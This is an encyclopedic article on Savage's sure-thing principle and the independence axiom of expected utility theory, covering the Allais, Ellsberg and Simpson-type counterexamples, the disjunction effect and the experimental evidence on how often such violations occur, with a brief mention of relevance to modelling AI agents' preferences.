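# Violations of the sure-thing principle: mistakes, richer utilities or a weaker axiom, and what follows for modelling AI agents

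## The sure-thing principle and the theory of expected utility

The sure-thing principle is a rule of decision theory under which a preference between two options should depend only on the cases in which their results differ. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) as one of the axioms from which he derived expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A chooser who follows that theory gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest sum.

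People often violate the sure-thing principle, and they do so in systematic ways. Theorists disagree about how to interpret this. On the mistake view, the violations are errors that the chooser should correct. On the richer-outcomes view, people obey the axiom once the description of an outcome includes factors such as disappointment, regret or fairness. On the weaker-axiom view, the original description of the outcomes was adequate and the axiom is too strong. Developers of AI agents face the same question when they write an agent's objective, infer preferences from human choices or test a language model for consistency.

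### The businessman and the postulate

*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) reprints Savage's illustration of a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. He considers the next presidential election relevant to the deal. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and decides that he would. He decides the same for the Republican. He concludes that he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage wrote that, except possibly for the assumption that preferences form an ordering, he knew of no other "extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

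To turn the story into an axiom, Savage needed a vocabulary. A *state* is a full description of how the uncertain matters turn out. Exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not know which. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which the Democrat wins. An *outcome* is what the chooser ends up with, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, illustrate the axiom with bets on a race between three horses. With other sums than theirs, the bets might look like this:

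| Act | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $20 | $0 | $60 |
| g | $20 | $10 | $45 |
| f′ | $50 | $0 | $60 |
| g′ | $50 | $10 | $45 |

If horse 1 wins, f and g both pay $20, so the choice between them matters only if horse 2 or horse 3 wins. The bets f′ and g′ differ from f and g only in paying $50 instead of $20 if horse 1 wins. A bettor who prefers f to g should therefore prefer f′ to g′.

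Savage's second postulate, P2, is the general form of this. Divide the states into an event I and the remaining states R. Suppose that f and g give the same outcomes as each other on I, and that f′ and g′ do too. Suppose also that f′ matches f on R, and g′ matches g on R. Then the chooser prefers f to g if and only if he prefers f′ to g′. The identical part on I is the *common consequence*. (Savage himself used "sure-thing principle" for P2 together with some neighbouring postulates. Most later authors mean P2 alone.)

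Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys P2. In the horse race, the expected utilities of f and g both contain the term p₁·u($20), where p₁ is the probability that horse 1 wins and u is the utility function. This term cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the column contains $50 instead, p₁·u($50) cancels, and the difference in expected utility is the same.

### Three claims that look like one

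The businessman's reasoning, P2 and the independence axiom for lotteries are three different claims, and people who discuss the subject often run them together.

The businessman's principle connects preferences at different states of knowledge. If you would prefer f on learning that B happened, and also on learning that it did not, you should prefer f now. Savage declined to use this as a postulate because, as Pearl recounts, it would have introduced undefined terms about knowledge and possibility, which would need postulates of their own. P2 contains no such terms and concerns only the chooser's present preferences between acts laid out in a table.

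The two are still closely related, because P2 lets us define preference given an event. We say that f is preferred to g given B if f is preferred to g once both have been changed to agree outside B. P2 guarantees that it does not matter what they agree on. With this definition, the businessman's conclusion follows in two steps. Suppose a contract makes the sale go through only if the Democrat wins. He would buy given a Democratic win, so he prefers this contract to not buying at all. He would also buy given a Republican win, so he prefers an outright purchase to the contract. Preferences are transitive (if a is preferred to b and b to c, then a is preferred to c), so he prefers buying to not buying.

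Going the other way, from the businessman example to P2, requires the extra assumption that a chooser who learns that R has happened must ignore what his acts would have given him under I. This assumption is substantial, and someone who accepts the businessman example can still deny it and so reject P2.

The independence axiom concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of prizes with known probabilities, and does not involve states. Under the axiom, if lottery P is better than lottery P′, then λP + (1 − λ)Q is better than λP′ + (1 − λ)Q for any lottery Q and any λ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. Now suppose she receives the option she chooses only if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. By the axiom, she should still choose the $40, which means preferring a 50% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $100.

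P2 and independence are equivalent only under further assumptions, which Fishburn and Wakker set out. First, the chooser must be indifferent between any two acts that yield the same prizes with the same probabilities, whichever states produce them. This is easy to grant for a roulette wheel, but it may not apply to an election or a war, where the probabilities are not given. Second, any event with positive probability must be divisible into less probable events. Third, preferences must be continuous. Fishburn and Wakker add that deriving independence from P2 is less elementary than people have sometimes thought.

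### What the theorems prove

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the result for lotteries in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Its modern form requires preferences to be complete (the chooser can compare any two lotteries), transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. A chooser meets all four conditions if and only if he ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function u.

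Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom, but they assumed it when they applied the operation of mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries. Doing so makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, as the axiom requires. Fishburn and Wakker trace the confusion that followed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, but Edmond Malinvaud did not publish his explanation of where von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it until 1952.

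Savage's theorem is more ambitious because it does not start from probabilities. It extracts them from preferences, together with utilities. Besides P2 it requires:

- that preferences are complete and transitive (P1);
- that which of two outcomes is better does not depend on the event in which they arrive (P3);
- that which of two events someone would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize (P4);
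- that the chooser is not indifferent between everything (P5);
- that he can always cut the states into pieces so small that changing an act on any one piece will not overturn a strict preference (P6).

A seventh postulate covers infinitely many outcomes. If the chooser's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is exactly one probability distribution over events, and a utility function, such that the chooser ranks acts by expected utility.

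P2 alone does not imply expected utility. Fishburn and Wakker show that, with standard ordering and continuity assumptions and at least three events that matter, P2 amounts to an additive formula, V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ), with a separate value function for each event. Expected utility is the special case in which every Vⱼ is the same utility function multiplied by the probability of the event. Someone who prefers an umbrella to a sun hat if it rains, and the hat if it does not, can satisfy P2 even though no single utility for umbrellas fits his choices.

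*The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* (Wakker, 1996) gives a stranger case, adapted from earlier work on qualitative probability. There are five states, and every bet pays either 1 or 0. The chooser would rather bet on state 4 than on "1 or 3", on "2 or 3" than on "1 or 4", on "1 or 5" than on "3 or 4", and on "1, 3 or 4" than on "2 or 5". His preferences, completed in the way Wakker specifies, satisfy both P2 and P4. Yet no probabilities can represent them. If they did, the probabilities of the four favoured bets would add up to more than those of the four rejected bets. But the two totals must be equal, because states 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each group of bets, and states 2 and 5 appear once. P6 would rule this case out, but it cannot hold with only five states.

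### Where the utilities come from

The utilities in these theorems come from choices among gambles. Suppose the worst prize is $0, with utility 0, and the best is $100, with utility 1. The utility of any prize in between is the probability at which the chooser finds a gamble that pays $100, and otherwise nothing, as good as that prize. If she is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100, then u($25) = 0.5.

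Suppose she now has a ticket with a 40% chance of $25, a 20% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of nothing. She likes $25 exactly as much as an even chance of $100, so by independence, replacing the $25 with that chance leaves the ticket as good as before. The ticket then offers only one prize, $100, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4. This probability is the ticket's expected utility, and she prefers tickets with higher expected utility.

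The construction explains how utility can be *curved in money* while expected utility is *linear in probabilities*. This woman values $25 at half of what she values $100, which fits a square-root curve, and she would accept $25 in hand in place of a gamble worth $50 on average. That is not irrational, and P2 allows it. Raising her chance of $100 from 0% to 1%, with nothing as the alternative, adds 0.01 to her expected utility, and so does raising it from 99% to 100%, whatever the shape of her utility curve for money. The French economist Maurice Allais targeted this linearity with the choices he presented against the theory in 1952.

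In these theorems, then, the preferences come first and the utilities summarise them. The theorems do not assume that a person consults an inner gauge of satisfaction and acts on the reading. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The scale has no natural zero or unit, as with temperature, so adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no choices. A square-root curve might mean that extra dollars please her less and less, or that she dislikes risk as such, and we cannot tell which from her choices among lotteries.

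According to Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, scholars have reached no consensus on whether the numbers also correspond to something in the mind. The theorems show that a chooser with orderly enough preferences behaves *as if* she were maximising an expected quantity, but they don't establish whether she actually computes one.

### When the act changes the odds

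The businessman's reasoning can fail if his choice affects who wins the election, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in 1982. Suppose the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances and that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Buying is a good deal once the election is over, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand because it could help the Democrat win.

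Suppose the deal is worth 10 units of utility, a Democratic mayor lowers utility by 100, and the purchase raises the Democrat's chances from 40% to 60%. Not buying has an expected utility of −40, and buying has 10 − 60 = −50. Buying is better in each column of the table but worse overall, because it makes a Democratic win more likely.

The statistician Colin Blyth had built a purely numerical case a decade earlier, out of Simpson's paradox, the reversal of a statistical association when one splits a population into groups. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* has figures small enough to play his game with. A university hires in two departments:

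| Department | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| History | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Geography | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Both together | 7 of 13 (54%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

You can choose between two one-dollar bets. In the first, you draw application files at random until you get a man's, and you win if the university hired him. In the second, you draw until you get a woman's, and you win if it hired her. If you knew that the file came from History, you would prefer to bet on a woman, because the university hired 25% of the women who applied there and 20% of the men. If you knew that it came from Geography, you would again prefer a woman, at 80% against 75%. The businessman's reasoning therefore favours betting on a woman. But a man is the better bet, because across both departments the university hired 7 in 13 of the men and 6 in 13 of the women.

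As in Jeffrey's story, the reversal arises because the probabilities depend on which bet you choose. The chance that your file comes from History, where hardly anyone gets in, is 5 in 13 if you bet on a man and 8 in 13 if you bet on a woman. The reversal disappears if that chance is the same for both bets. For example, if the file were equally likely to come from either department, a bet on a woman would win 52.5% of the time and a bet on a man 47.5%. In general, an act's expected utility is an average of its expected utilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. If f has the higher expected utility in both cases and the weights are the same for f and g, f also has the higher expected utility overall.

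The businessman's principle therefore needs the proviso that **the choice between the acts must not change the probability of the event**. Jeffrey required that the acts have "no tendency to facilitate or impede" any of the states (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021), and that the states be probabilistically independent of the acts. Pearl calls the second requirement overkill. Women may be more likely than men to seek a treatment, which makes sex and treatment statistically dependent, but taking the treatment doesn't change a person's sex. Pearl therefore excludes only *causal* influence, and writes the proviso as P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where "do" marks an act that someone performs rather than one an observer merely learns about. Pearl's version seems right for a person weighing what her choice will bring about. Jeffrey had a reason to require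 more, since his decision theory treats an act as evidence about the state.

Sources disagree about whether these are real counterexamples. Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox*, calls the Simpson-type cases spurious. Pearl insists that Blyth's game is genuine, and reports Blyth's recollection that Savage was at first worried by it and later denied that it affected his principle. The answer depends largely on which principle is meant. Blyth's game is a counterexample to the informal wording, "if you would prefer it either way, prefer it now", but not to P2. A state in Savage's sense would have to fix the whole order in which the files come up, and in a given state the first man's file may be from History while the first woman's is from Geography. "My file is from History" is then a different event under each bet, so it cannot divide the table into columns.

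Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general theory. They argue that the sure-thing principle is not a principle of logic and can fail, but that where acts have causes and effects, it follows from coherent preferences plus a condition of causal independence. These arguments do not explain the violations that psychologists and economists collect. When the uncertainty is a draw from an urn or a spin of a wheel, the subject's choice cannot influence the result, so causal independence holds.

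### Why it seems compelling

Paul Samuelson, the leading American economic theorist of the period, did not find the axiom obvious. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) describes him as a severe critic of the theory at first. By 1952 he was defending it in print, and his argument is still the best short case for independence.

The argument starts from a contrast with ordinary goods. A man offered a left shoe or a left glove will take the shoe if he already owns the matching right shoe, and the glove if he owns the right glove. What he already owns rightly affects what he wants, because goods used together can complement or spoil one another. A rule requiring him to ignore the goods common to both of his possible baskets would be silly. Yet Fishburn and Wakker point out that this rule and P2 are mathematically the same condition, except that the rule applies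 to goods and P2 to states.

Prizes for heads and tails can't complement each other as a pair of shoes does, because only one state will occur and nobody can collect both prizes. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, wrote that "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive* had won him over. In an example from HET Website's *The Early Debates*, one travel agency offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, another offers the same chance of a ticket to London, and both give London theatre vouchers to customers who don't win the ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but nobody gets both, so a customer who prefers Paris has no reason to choose the London agency.

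Accounts differ on what changed Samuelson's mind. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) credits a sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage, which said that "any sane preferer" would choose action II over action I if II never has a worse consequence and has a better one in some possible event. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first persuaded him with a book-making argument, about bets that lock in a loss, and that Samuelson later found exclusivity more convincing.

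Savage's sentence can require more than it appears to, depending on what "consequence" means. If a consequence is a final prize, the sentence only forbids taking an option that is worse in some states and better in none, which people who reject P2 can accept. If a consequence can itself be a lottery ticket, the sentence implies independence. When heads gives ticket P or P′ and tails gives ticket Q, anyone who prefers P to P′ must prefer the gamble that includes P. The axiom for single lotteries then follows, provided that the chooser treats a two-stage gamble as equal to a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances.

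Exclusivity shows that outcomes in different states cannot interact the way a left and a right shoe do, but they may still interact in other ways. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who passed up a certain fortune than to someone who was probably going to win nothing anyway. A chooser may also care about how widely an act's possible results are spread, which depends on the whole act rather than on any single state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing utilities to adding masses, where replacing an object with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker observe that experiments have put this beyond dispute for masses. In experiments with lotteries, however, replacing one component with another that people value equally can change how they value the whole lottery.

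## Choices that break the principle

### Allais's two choices

Allais devised his counterexample in 1952, the year in which he led the French critics of expected utility against Samuelson and Savage at a conference in Paris. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, reconstructs the dispute. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters turned into dollars. Imagine that someone offers you one of these:

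- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Now imagine that the offer is one of these instead:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They choose A because giving up a certain million seems foolish when they could end up with nothing. They choose D because they will probably win nothing either way, and D's prize is five times as large while its chance of winning is only slightly lower, at 10% rather than 11%.

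To compare the options, put 100 numbered tickets in a drum and draw one:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The last column is the common consequence, which is $1 million for both A and B and nothing for both C and D. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so by P2 anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

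The same thing in algebra shows that no utility function over money fits the popular pattern. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) leaves

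0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Choosing B and C leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. Only choosing A and C, or B and D, is consistent with expected utility.

Allais stated the choices as probabilities, without tickets. This leaves open whether the draws that win under B also win under D, so the choices conflict with the independence axiom rather than with P2. Mongin notes that Allais still aimed them at Savage's principle, and that people at the Paris conference often overlooked the difference. Deriving the conflict with independence also requires assuming that B is equivalent to a two-stage lottery, with an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of entering a second draw, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11. Someone who sees these as different options could choose A and D without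 violating independence, although she would still not be maximising expected utility over the prizes.

Some definite numbers will help. Suppose that a sample chooser has a utility of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.5 for $5 million. Her utility curve bends sharply. She would turn down a 60% chance of $5 million, which is worth $3 million on average, for $1 million in hand. Her expected utilities are:

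| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 × 1.5 | 0.15 |

Expected utility theory therefore recommends B and D. The gap in expected utility is 0.04 in both choices, because the common consequence adds the same amount to both options in each choice. If u($5M) were below 1.1, the theory would recommend A and C instead. No value of u($5M) changes only one of the two recommendations.

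### What "non-linear utility" can mean

People often respond to the Allais pattern by saying it merely shows that utility is non-linear. That could mean at least three things, with very different consequences.

It could mean that utility is curved in money. Curvature doesn't explain these choices, because the sample chooser's utility is already curved and the algebra above holds for every curve.

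It could also mean that utility depends on more than money. If the sample chooser takes B and draws ticket 1, she gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and she may find that much worse than getting nothing after taking D. Suppose she gives the first outcome a utility of −5 instead of 0. The value of B drops to 1.04 − 0.05 = 0.99, so she prefers A, and she still prefers D to C. The contradiction disappears because "u($0)" now refers to a different outcome in each inequality. She is still maximising expected utility, but over outcomes described more fully.

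Or it could mean that her valuation is non-linear in the *probabilities*. If the outcomes and their utilities stay the same, but she treats the 1% chance of nothing in B as 6% and the 89% chance of $1 million as 84%, then B is worth 0.15 + 0.84 = 0.99, and she prefers A. If she takes the 10% and 11% chances as stated, she also prefers D. This time she is not maximising expected utility, which is by definition linear in the probabilities.

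The three views differ on what is wrong when a person wants A and D. On the mistake view, the theory is fine and she should change one of her answers. On the richer-outcomes view, the table of tickets has the wrong entries, because it uses "$0" for two experiences that she values differently. On the weaker-axiom view, the entries are right, but P2 should not require her to ignore the last column. Allais held the weaker-axiom view. Mongin shows that Allais meant the example as an argument about the "rational man" and thought that very prudent people had good reason to choose A and D. Economists came to treat the example mainly as an experimental refutation of the theory only from the late 1970s. The choices alone do not show which view is correct, so some experimenters asked people to reconsider their choices.

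### Scaling down the odds

Allais had a second example, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later restated with smaller sums. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) uses this version as an illustration. Subjects choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

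The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four, hence the name *common-ratio effect*. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000). The second implies 0.20·u($4,000) > 0.25·u($3,000) or, multiplied by four, 0.8·u($4,000) > u($3,000). Again, no utility function over money fits both choices. The second pair mixes each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing, and this reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

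### How often the patterns appear

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann pooled data from 39 articles, with 143 versions of the common-ratio test and almost 15,000 pairs of answers. The usual effect appeared in 59% of the versions. Another 30% showed no systematic effect, and in the remaining 10% or so people tended to switch in the opposite direction.

Counts like these may partly reflect noise. People sometimes choose an option they do not prefer, and they do so more often when the two options are close in value. Scaling down the probabilities brings the options closer. Suppose someone prefers the safer option in both pairs, but picks it 95% of the time in the first pair and only 65% of the time in the second. If her slips are independent, she will produce the common-ratio pattern 33% of the time (0.95 × 0.35) and its reverse 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.65). An experimenter would see a strong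 common-ratio effect even though her preferences obey the axiom.

McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore proposed asking people to value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation tests are also biased. They propose a stricter test based on choices and prove that it is unbiased under common models of random choice. Applying it to existing data, they find the effect highly prevalent.

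Simple noise also does not easily explain some of the results. In one design that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 85% of 192 people preferred a hypothetical $60 for certain to an 80% chance of $100, and 70% of the same people then preferred a 20% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $60. Random slips can shrink a majority towards half, but they should not reverse it.

The original Allais choices are less exposed to this problem. The gap in expected utility is the same in both of them (0.04 for the sample chooser), so if slips depend only on the gap, A with D and B with C should be equally common. Researchers therefore compare how often the two patterns occur. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, did this for 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The familiar pattern, A with D, was significantly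 more common in 38 experiments and B with C in 16, with no significant difference in the other 27.

The details of the design matter a great deal. In a manuscript version of the study, Blavatskyy and colleagues list the results experiment by experiment, and a few of them show the range:

| Experiment | People | A with D | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, hypothetical millions | 236 | 44% | 7% |
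| Conlisk, the same prizes in a three-step format | 212 | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, hypothetical millions | 401 | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students, real prizes up to about $28 | 74 | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes, near-even split | 155 | 3% | 56% |

The "near-even split" in the last row refers to how the experimenter builds B out of A. Allais took 11 percentage points from the $1 million prize and moved 10 of them up to $5 million and 1 down to nothing. This makes the chances in C and D, 11% and 10%, look almost the same, which probably encourages people to choose the bigger prize. When an experimenter moves about as much probability down as up, the chances in C and D no longer look alike, and choosing B and C often becomes the more common violation.

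The effects of real money and small prizes are hard to separate in the table, because experimenters who pay real money nearly always offer small prizes. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' regression, hypothetical payment raised the frequency of A with D by about 10 percentage points, but this estimate is not statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same article. The evidence is stronger for an effect of format. Describing the options as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, instead of as compound lotteries or frequencies, raised the frequency of A with D by about 13 points.

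The claim that people lean towards A and D in particular can fairly be called "fragile". That fragility does less to defend the independence axiom, because people who choose B and C violate it too. In the Baillon experiment, almost 60% of the subjects violated the axiom, mostly in the direction Allais did not predict. The best evidence for expected utility comes from experiments with students, such as Huck and Müller's, in which more than nine in ten were consistent at low stakes.

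Some evidence also comes from animals that choose repeatedly and receive what they choose. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three rhesus monkeys thousands of choices between gambles for juice or water. Changes that should not have affected preferences reversed them in only 8% of tests, but noticeably shifted how often the monkeys chose each gamble in 46%. A model that weights probabilities non-linearly explained the choices better than one with only a curved utility for the reward. The comparison did not include models with richer outcomes, so it distinguishes between only two of the three meanings of "non-linear utility".

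### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's subjects know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published an example that conflicts directly with P2, in which the person choosing does not know some of the probabilities.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in some unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and you can bet on its colour:

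| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet with the known probability of winning, a tendency called *ambiguity aversion*. Red wins with probability 1/3, whereas black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, whereas "red or yellow" could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

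The yellow column shows the common consequence, since the bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Under P2, this change should make no difference, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg's bettors prefer red to black but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

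Their choices also rule out any single assignment of probabilities. Let r, b and y be the probabilities that a bettor attaches to red, black and yellow. If she maximises expected utility and prefers $100 to nothing, she prefers the bet on red to the bet on black only if r > b, and she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, even if she ignores the information that 30 of the balls are red.

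This case is harder to explain than Allais's in one respect. There are only two prizes, so the curvature of utility cannot matter, and distorting the probabilities does not help either. Suppose she applies an increasing function w to each probability before using it. Her first choice gives w(r) > w(b), which again means r > b, and her second gives w(b + y) > w(r + y), which again means b > r. To explain her behaviour without redescribing the outcomes, we have to drop the assumption that she has one probability for each event.

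The urn also raises a problem for Samuelson's argument that prizes in different states cannot complement one another. Nobody collects both the black prize and the yellow prize, but adding the yellow prize to a bet on black, unlike adding it to a bet on red, removes the uncertainty about how many of the 60 balls will win. Someone who cares about knowing her chances will value the combination for that reason. The three views disagree about whether she *should* care.

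One explanation is that the bettor distrusts the organiser. If she thinks the organiser will fill the urn after hearing her bet, and will fill it to make her lose, her choice affects the probabilities. Jeffrey's and Pearl's versions of the businessman's principle apply only when it doesn't, so she has done nothing inconsistent. This explanation doesn't work if the organiser seals the urn before she bets and she believes it was sealed.

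### When people do not know what happened

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested the reasoning of Savage's businessman, using situations in which people either knew or didn't know how an event had turned out. They called the violations they found the *disjunction effect*.

In Tversky and Shafir's best-known experiment, 98 students imagined that they had just played a game with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play again (described in Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020, *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*). They answered first supposing they had won, a week later supposing they had lost, and ten days after that supposing they would not learn the result until they had decided. The second game was accepted by 69% after a win and 59% after a loss, but by only 36% when the result was unknown. Three separate groups of 71 students,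 who each answered one version, gave similar figures of 69%, 57% and 38%.

Tversky and Shafir proposed that people look for reasons. A student who has won can afford to play again with the winnings, and one who has lost can try to win the money back. A student who does not know whether they won cannot rely on either reason, even though one of them must apply.

In the second experiment, students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap trip to Hawaii, on an offer about to expire. They could buy it, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Some imagined that they had passed and others that they had failed. In each group, a little over half bought the trip and about three in ten paid the $5. Among students who would not learn their result for two days, only about a third bought the trip and about six in ten paid the $5. Many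 of them seem to have paid for information that would not have changed their choice.

In a third study, Shafir and Tversky used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Students played a series of one-shot games and understood that each was against a different opponent. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report that students defected on 97% of trials when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know.

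### What group percentages can prove

The businessman's principle is about what one person prefers. All three results appear to violate it, but most of their figures are about groups. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, give a simple example of why this difference matters. Suppose that half of a population would take the second gamble only if they knew they had won the first, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. Nobody would take it without knowing the outcome of the first. The rates are then 50%, 50% and 0%, a larger drop than Tversky and Shafir found, but nobody has broken the principle because nobody would accept in *both* of the known cases.

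To show a violation from group figures, one has to show that some people would accept in both cases. Suppose that 90% would accept after a win and 80% after a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one of the cases, so at least 70% would accept in both. If everyone obeys the principle, at least 70% must also accept without knowing. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the general rule the *disjunction law*. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares who take an action in the two known cases, and x is the share who take it without knowing, then

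x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ x ≤ x₁ + x₂.

If the group figures fall outside this range, at least one person broke the principle. Figures inside the range don't show whether anyone broke it, and they can occur even if everyone did.

When separate groups of students were offered Tversky and Shafir's gamble, their choices were consistent with the sure-thing principle. After a win 69% accepted, and after a loss 57% did, so the share who would accept in both cases could be as low as 26% (69% + 57% − 100%). The principle requires only those students to accept without knowing the result, and 38% did. The holiday figures are also consistent with the principle. If a little over half buy after a pass and a little over half after a fail, only about a tenth may be students who would buy in both cases. The rest could have had different plans for the two results, and for them $5 is a reasonable price for waiting to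 find out.

The Prisoner's Dilemma figures violate the law, which requires at least 97% + 84% − 100% = 81% to defect without knowing the opponent's choice. The actual rate was 63%. This is the strongest of the three results at the level of the group. However, the rates are shares of trials, with several trials per student, while the law assumes a large population in which each person has settled preferences. Some students may also have felt that cooperating made it more likely that an opponent who reasoned like them would cooperate. For those students, the opponent's choice was not independent of their own, so the businessman's principle does not clearly apply.

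The version of the gamble in which the same students answered all three questions allows a more direct check. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens count 30 violators among the 98 students. Twenty-six would play after a win and after a loss but not without knowing the outcome, and four would play only without knowing. Another 14 would play in all three cases, so 26 of the 40 students who would play after a win and after a loss, nearly two thirds, refused when they didn't know the outcome.

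### Replications of the disjunction effect

Later experimenters have had difficulty reproducing the gamble result. Broekaert and colleagues collected 1,119 complete sets of answers online and analysed the 822 from people who passed their attention checks. The stakes were imaginary, as in the original, and ranged from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200. Some participants first answered the questions where the result was known, and others started with those where it was unknown.

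The results depended on the order. When the known results came first, the overall rate of gambling without knowing lay between the two known rates, as expected. When the unknown results came first, people gambled more without knowing than they did after either a win or a loss, the reverse of the disjunction effect. The more risk-averse participants showed the original effect when the known results came first and the reverse effect when the unknown results did, while the less risk-averse showed neither. At the original stakes, the share who accepted in both known cases but refused in the unknown one was 8.1% in one order and 6.5% in the other, compared with 27% in 1992. Broekaert and colleagues treat individual answers as partly random and found no evidence that people violated the principle itself.

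*New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy, 2017) reports a smaller experiment with a real coin and 101 Indian students, in which the rates were 76%, 58% and 55%. The group that did not know the result had only 31 students, so a drop from 58% to 55% amounts to one person.

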